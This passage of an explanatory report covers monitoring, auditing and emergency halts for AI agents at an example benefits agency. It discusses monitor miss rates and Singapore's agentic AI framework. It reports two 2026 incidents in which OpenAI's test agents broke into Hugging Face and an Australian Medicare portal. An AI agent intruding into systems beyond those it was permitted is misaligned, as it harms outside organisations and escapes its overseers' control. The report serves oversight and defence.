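A monitor's ability to catch errors also depends on the information it receives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses failed agent runs and reports that 72% of the records contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. A monitor that reads the records closely therefore has a good chance of finding errors. However, the paper also cites research in which a checker with the same information as the worker added little. At the example agency, the monitor should therefore receive the employer's wage data directly and not through the agent's notes.

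In a separate test of deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a safety company that worked with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The automated check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves.

### Samples, and a way to halt every copy

Auditing single actions at random is a poor way to find rare harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 actions has about a 74% chance of including no harmful ones. The analyst will learn more from auditing finished claims, because she can compare the payment with the correct amount. She should add extra claims in which the agents cut a payment to her sample.

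The halt has to work quickly, because the 200 agents take about 167 actions a minute. If staff spend ten minutes looking for the right password, the agents will take almost 1,700 more actions. The halt must also reach every copy, including those in forgotten test systems. The agency therefore needs a list of all running agents and the accounts they use, and it should also rehearse the halt outside office hours.

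Some claims will be half finished when the agents stop. An agent may have cut a payment but not yet sent the letter that explains the right to appeal. The EU AI Act requires a stop to leave the system in a safe state. For an agent, this should mean that each unfinished claim either returns to its earlier payment or goes to a caseworker.

### Two incidents in 2026

Twice in 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, discovered that agents in its internal tests had broken into other organisations' computer systems. One break-in affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and the other affected a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

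| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The victim knew of it | By 16 July, through its own detection | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI informed the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from the start of the break-in to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

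Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If it had waited to hear from OpenAI, it would have learned of the attack at least four days later.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. According to its technical report, staff traced a security alert on 27 June to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised server offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI stopped them on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert. It admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

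Shutting down every copy took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model family involved had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

The Medicare case was slower at almost every stage. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing its agents' past activity, and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, four weeks later. The email arrived in a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, according to documents tabled in parliament (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Staff confirmed the weakness on the following Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later.

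Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay far too long and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. OpenAI said it had needed the time between discovery and notice to validate and investigate the facts (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It could have sent a provisional warning, since Services Australia confirmed the problem in only five days, including a weekend. The damage was small, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

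### What an agency has to detect for itself

Services Australia neither provided nor deployed the agent that entered its Medicare portal, and it had no contractual right to logs and no power to stop the agent. An agency in that position can only watch its own systems, including old ones that seem unimportant. The portal was an outdated system holding statistics, and the government now wants to move its data elsewhere. Security staff could test their alerts with a red-team attack on such a portal and time how long they take to notice it.

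An agency also has to watch what its own AI agents do outside its network. The example agency should record every message its agents send outside the network and every outside connection they make. Otherwise it may first learn of a problem from an angry employer or another government department.

Alerts help only if somebody acts on them. The OpenAI staff who looked into the June alert found the cause and let the tests continue. A stricter rule would require whoever is on duty to halt the agents whenever one goes beyond its permitted systems, before investigating why. At the example agency, an hour's halt for a false alarm would delay 200 claims, which is a modest disruption.

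Monitoring should also cover trials. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but the company had not used it in the test environment. OpenAI made this assessment itself, knowing what to look for. Still, an agency could easily make the same mistake by waiting until its pilot has ended to start monitoring.

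Finally, outsiders need a quick way to warn the agency. A security inbox that staff read once a day is too slow for an agent that acts every minute. The example agency could publish a telephone number that staff answer day and night, and acknowledge each warning within an hour.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The framework makes recommendations to organisations in general, not only to government agencies.

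The framework has four parts. Under the first two, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should limit what agents can do and access before they start, and define significant checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The other two cover technical controls and the responsibilities of users. Putting limits and checkpoints first fits the evidence fairly well, because limits work even when nobody is watching, and people review a few significant steps better than a long series of routine ones. However, a checkpoint adds little if the reviewer sees only the agent's own summary.

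The framework recommends giving users information about what an agent can do, a contact in case it malfunctions, and training in oversight that maintains essential human skills (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026)). Maintaining these skills matters more with agents than with a system that only flags claims, because newly hired caseworkers would never process a claim from start to finish. The monthly practice without the system would have to cover whole claims and include more than a few caseworkers at a time.
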